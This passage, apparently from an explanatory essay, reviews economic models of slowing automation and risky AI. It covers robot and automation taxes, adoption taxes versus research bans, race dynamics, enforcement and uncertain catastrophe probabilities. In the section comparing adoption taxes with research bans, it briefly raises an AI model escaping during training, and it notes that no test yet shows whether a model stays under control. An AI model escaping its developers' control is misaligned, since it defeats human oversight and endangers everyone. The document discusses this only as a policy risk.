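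If the danger comes from developing new technology rather than having it, faster progress may not reduce the total risk. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress, *Ȧ*, raised to the power *ζ*. Without any safety policy, the total risk of passing through a given level of technology is then proportional to *Ȧ*^(*ζ*−1). If *ζ* is 1, speed makes no difference, and if it is 2, going twice as fast doubles the total risk. For AI, a value above 1 is plausible, since companies in a hurry have less time to test each model before they build the next. Even then, faster progress could be safer if the government's safety measures were good enough.

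The argument also assumes that all technology speeds up together, so it doesn't apply if AI becomes more capable while the means of controlling it lag behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies. In a later version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Their argument is a strong objection to halting technological progress in general, but a much weaker one to slowing a single dangerous technology.

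### Automation that outpaces workers

Economists have traditionally recommended that governments let automation spread and compensate the workers who lose their jobs. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a reason to slow automation when governments cannot compensate those workers well enough. In their model, a displaced worker needs time to find a new occupation, may be unemployed or retraining for a while, and is less productive afterwards. Her income drops, and she would like to borrow until it partly recovers, but lenders refuse.

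If *σ* measures how fast extra consumption loses value, an extra dollar is worth *c*^(−*σ*) to someone who consumes *c*. Slower automation that pays her *a* more now and *b* less in *t* years therefore helps her if

*a* × *c*₀^(−*σ*) > *b* × e^(−*ρt*) × *c*ₜ^(−*σ*).

Suppose it pays her $1,000 more this year and $1,200 less in five years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the later loss is worth $1,033 today, so someone who could borrow would refuse. But if she is living on $30,000 now and will have $40,000 then, with *σ* at 2, a dollar now is worth 1.78 times as much to her as a dollar then. The $1,000 is therefore worth as much to her as $1,780 in five years, which is more than the $1,200 she would lose, so she should accept. Companies ignore this difference because they discount their profits at the market interest rate.

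Beraja and Zorzi fitted a fuller version of the model to American data. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy extends this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation at about 5 per cent initially, rising to 7 per cent over a decade and falling to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.8 per cent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations 0.08 per cent, although in theory a tax combined with help for people changing jobs could leave nobody worse off.

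Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, reach a similar conclusion from a concern about inequality. Their robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. The government wants to support routine workers but can see only what people earn, not how hard it is for them to earn it. A specialist could therefore work less and collect the same support. If *w*ᵣ and *w*ₙ are the hourly wages of routine workers and specialists, and a routine worker works *h* hours, the specialist can match that income in

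*h* × *w*ᵣ/*w*ₙ hours.

A routine worker paid $20 an hour earns $40,000 in 2,000 hours, while a specialist paid $60 an hour earns it in 667. If a robot tax narrowed the gap, with wages of $22 and $55, the specialist would need 800 hours to match the routine worker's income. Specialists would then be less tempted to cut their hours to collect government support, so the government could make that support more generous.

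In the working-paper version by Rebelo and colleagues, the best tax on robots is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the second decade and 0.6 per cent in the third. It then falls to zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs before automation have retired. Younger people can still choose other skills, and generous support for routine work would discourage that. The government has to commit to this plan in advance, since in every later decade it will be tempted to keep taxing robots to help the people then doing routine work.

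This result may not apply to AI, which seems to be hurting computer science graduates. If AI mainly replaced highly paid specialists, it would narrow the wage gap, and taxing it could widen the gap again. Beraja and Zorzi's argument applies whichever workers lose their jobs, as long as there are other occupations for them to move into, so it would be a poor guide if AI took over most kinds of work at once.

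### Taxing adoption or banning research

Neither model of job loss supports a ban on research. Workers lose income when a company installs a machine, not when an engineer designs it, and the reason for delay disappears once the displaced workers have found other jobs or retired. A ban on research would address a problem that lasts about 25 years by depriving later generations of a machine that would still be useful to them.

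A tax also stops the least useful machines first. A 6 per cent tax adds $60,000 to the price of a machine that costs $1 million. A company will then give up a machine that would have saved it $1.03 million but will still buy one that saves $1.5 million. A ban on research stops both. It also has the main difficulty of Bergland's policy on farm machinery, which is that officials must judge machines nobody has built yet.

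Compensating displaced workers would be better than taxing automation if governments could do it. In Beraja and Zorzi's main model, a government that could fully make up for workers' inability to borrow would have no reason to slow automation. They estimate that paying the average displaced worker about $20,000 would help as much as the tax, but the total cost would far exceed what the United States budgets for workers displaced by trade. The case for a tax on automation is therefore strongest where voters will not pay for compensation.

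The models of catastrophe are less clear-cut. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, disaster comes from using the technology, so they too favour limits on adoption, and research could help people learn about the danger sooner. But a tax on adoption would not stop an AI model from escaping during training. If training is dangerous, a limit has to cover development. If the yearly risk is above *g*/*v*, Jones's rule supports a halt. Even then, the halt should end if researchers can bring the risk down, so a ban that also stopped safety research would be counterproductive.

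### What the models leave out

Most of these models have one government and no rivals. Suppose the risk in the 40-year-old's case is 2 per cent, so that giving up AI costs her $160,000 and saves her $192,000. Suppose also that a rival country may build the same system anyway, that two such projects are no riskier than one, and that her country would get none of the benefit of the rival's AI if it stopped its own. If the chance that the rival builds the system is above one in six, stopping saves her less than the $160,000 it costs, and her country should go ahead. If the benefits of the rival's AI would reach her too, stopping remains the better choice. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition and finds that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical factors.

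The models also assume that everyone obeys. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company that exceeds the cap faces an infinite penalty, and they leave open how anyone would monitor and enforce the cap. A tax on automation would still slow most of the job losses if one company in ten evaded it, but a limit on dangerous training might work only if every developer complied.

Real officials may misuse the power to restrict AI. Suppose a power to pause AI lowers the risk of extinction by one chance in 2,400, which is worth $4,000 to the 40-year-old. If there is a 10 per cent chance that officials will use it to delay AI for ten years without good reason, costing her $40,000, the expected harm cancels the benefit. Courts and expiry dates could reduce that chance, but none of these models includes such safeguards.

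The probabilities are the hardest part to estimate, because there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. Jones describes his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent as "completely made up", yet in his model people should use AI for years at the lower risk and not at all at the higher one. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median answer from a survey of AI researchers, about 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe, and doubled it to include lesser disasters.

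Averaging high and low estimates of the risk does not solve a government's problem. If it thinks that risks of 0.1 and 5 per cent are equally likely, the average is about 2.6 per cent, and the 40-year-old should do without AI, even though there is an even chance that the risk is small enough to ignore. If she could learn which figure was right before choosing, she would use AI only if the risk was 0.1 per cent. That knowledge would be worth about $75,000 to her, far more than the $4,000 cost of waiting a year. But waiting is worthwhile only if it reveals which figure is right, and nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model will stay under control outside the laboratory.
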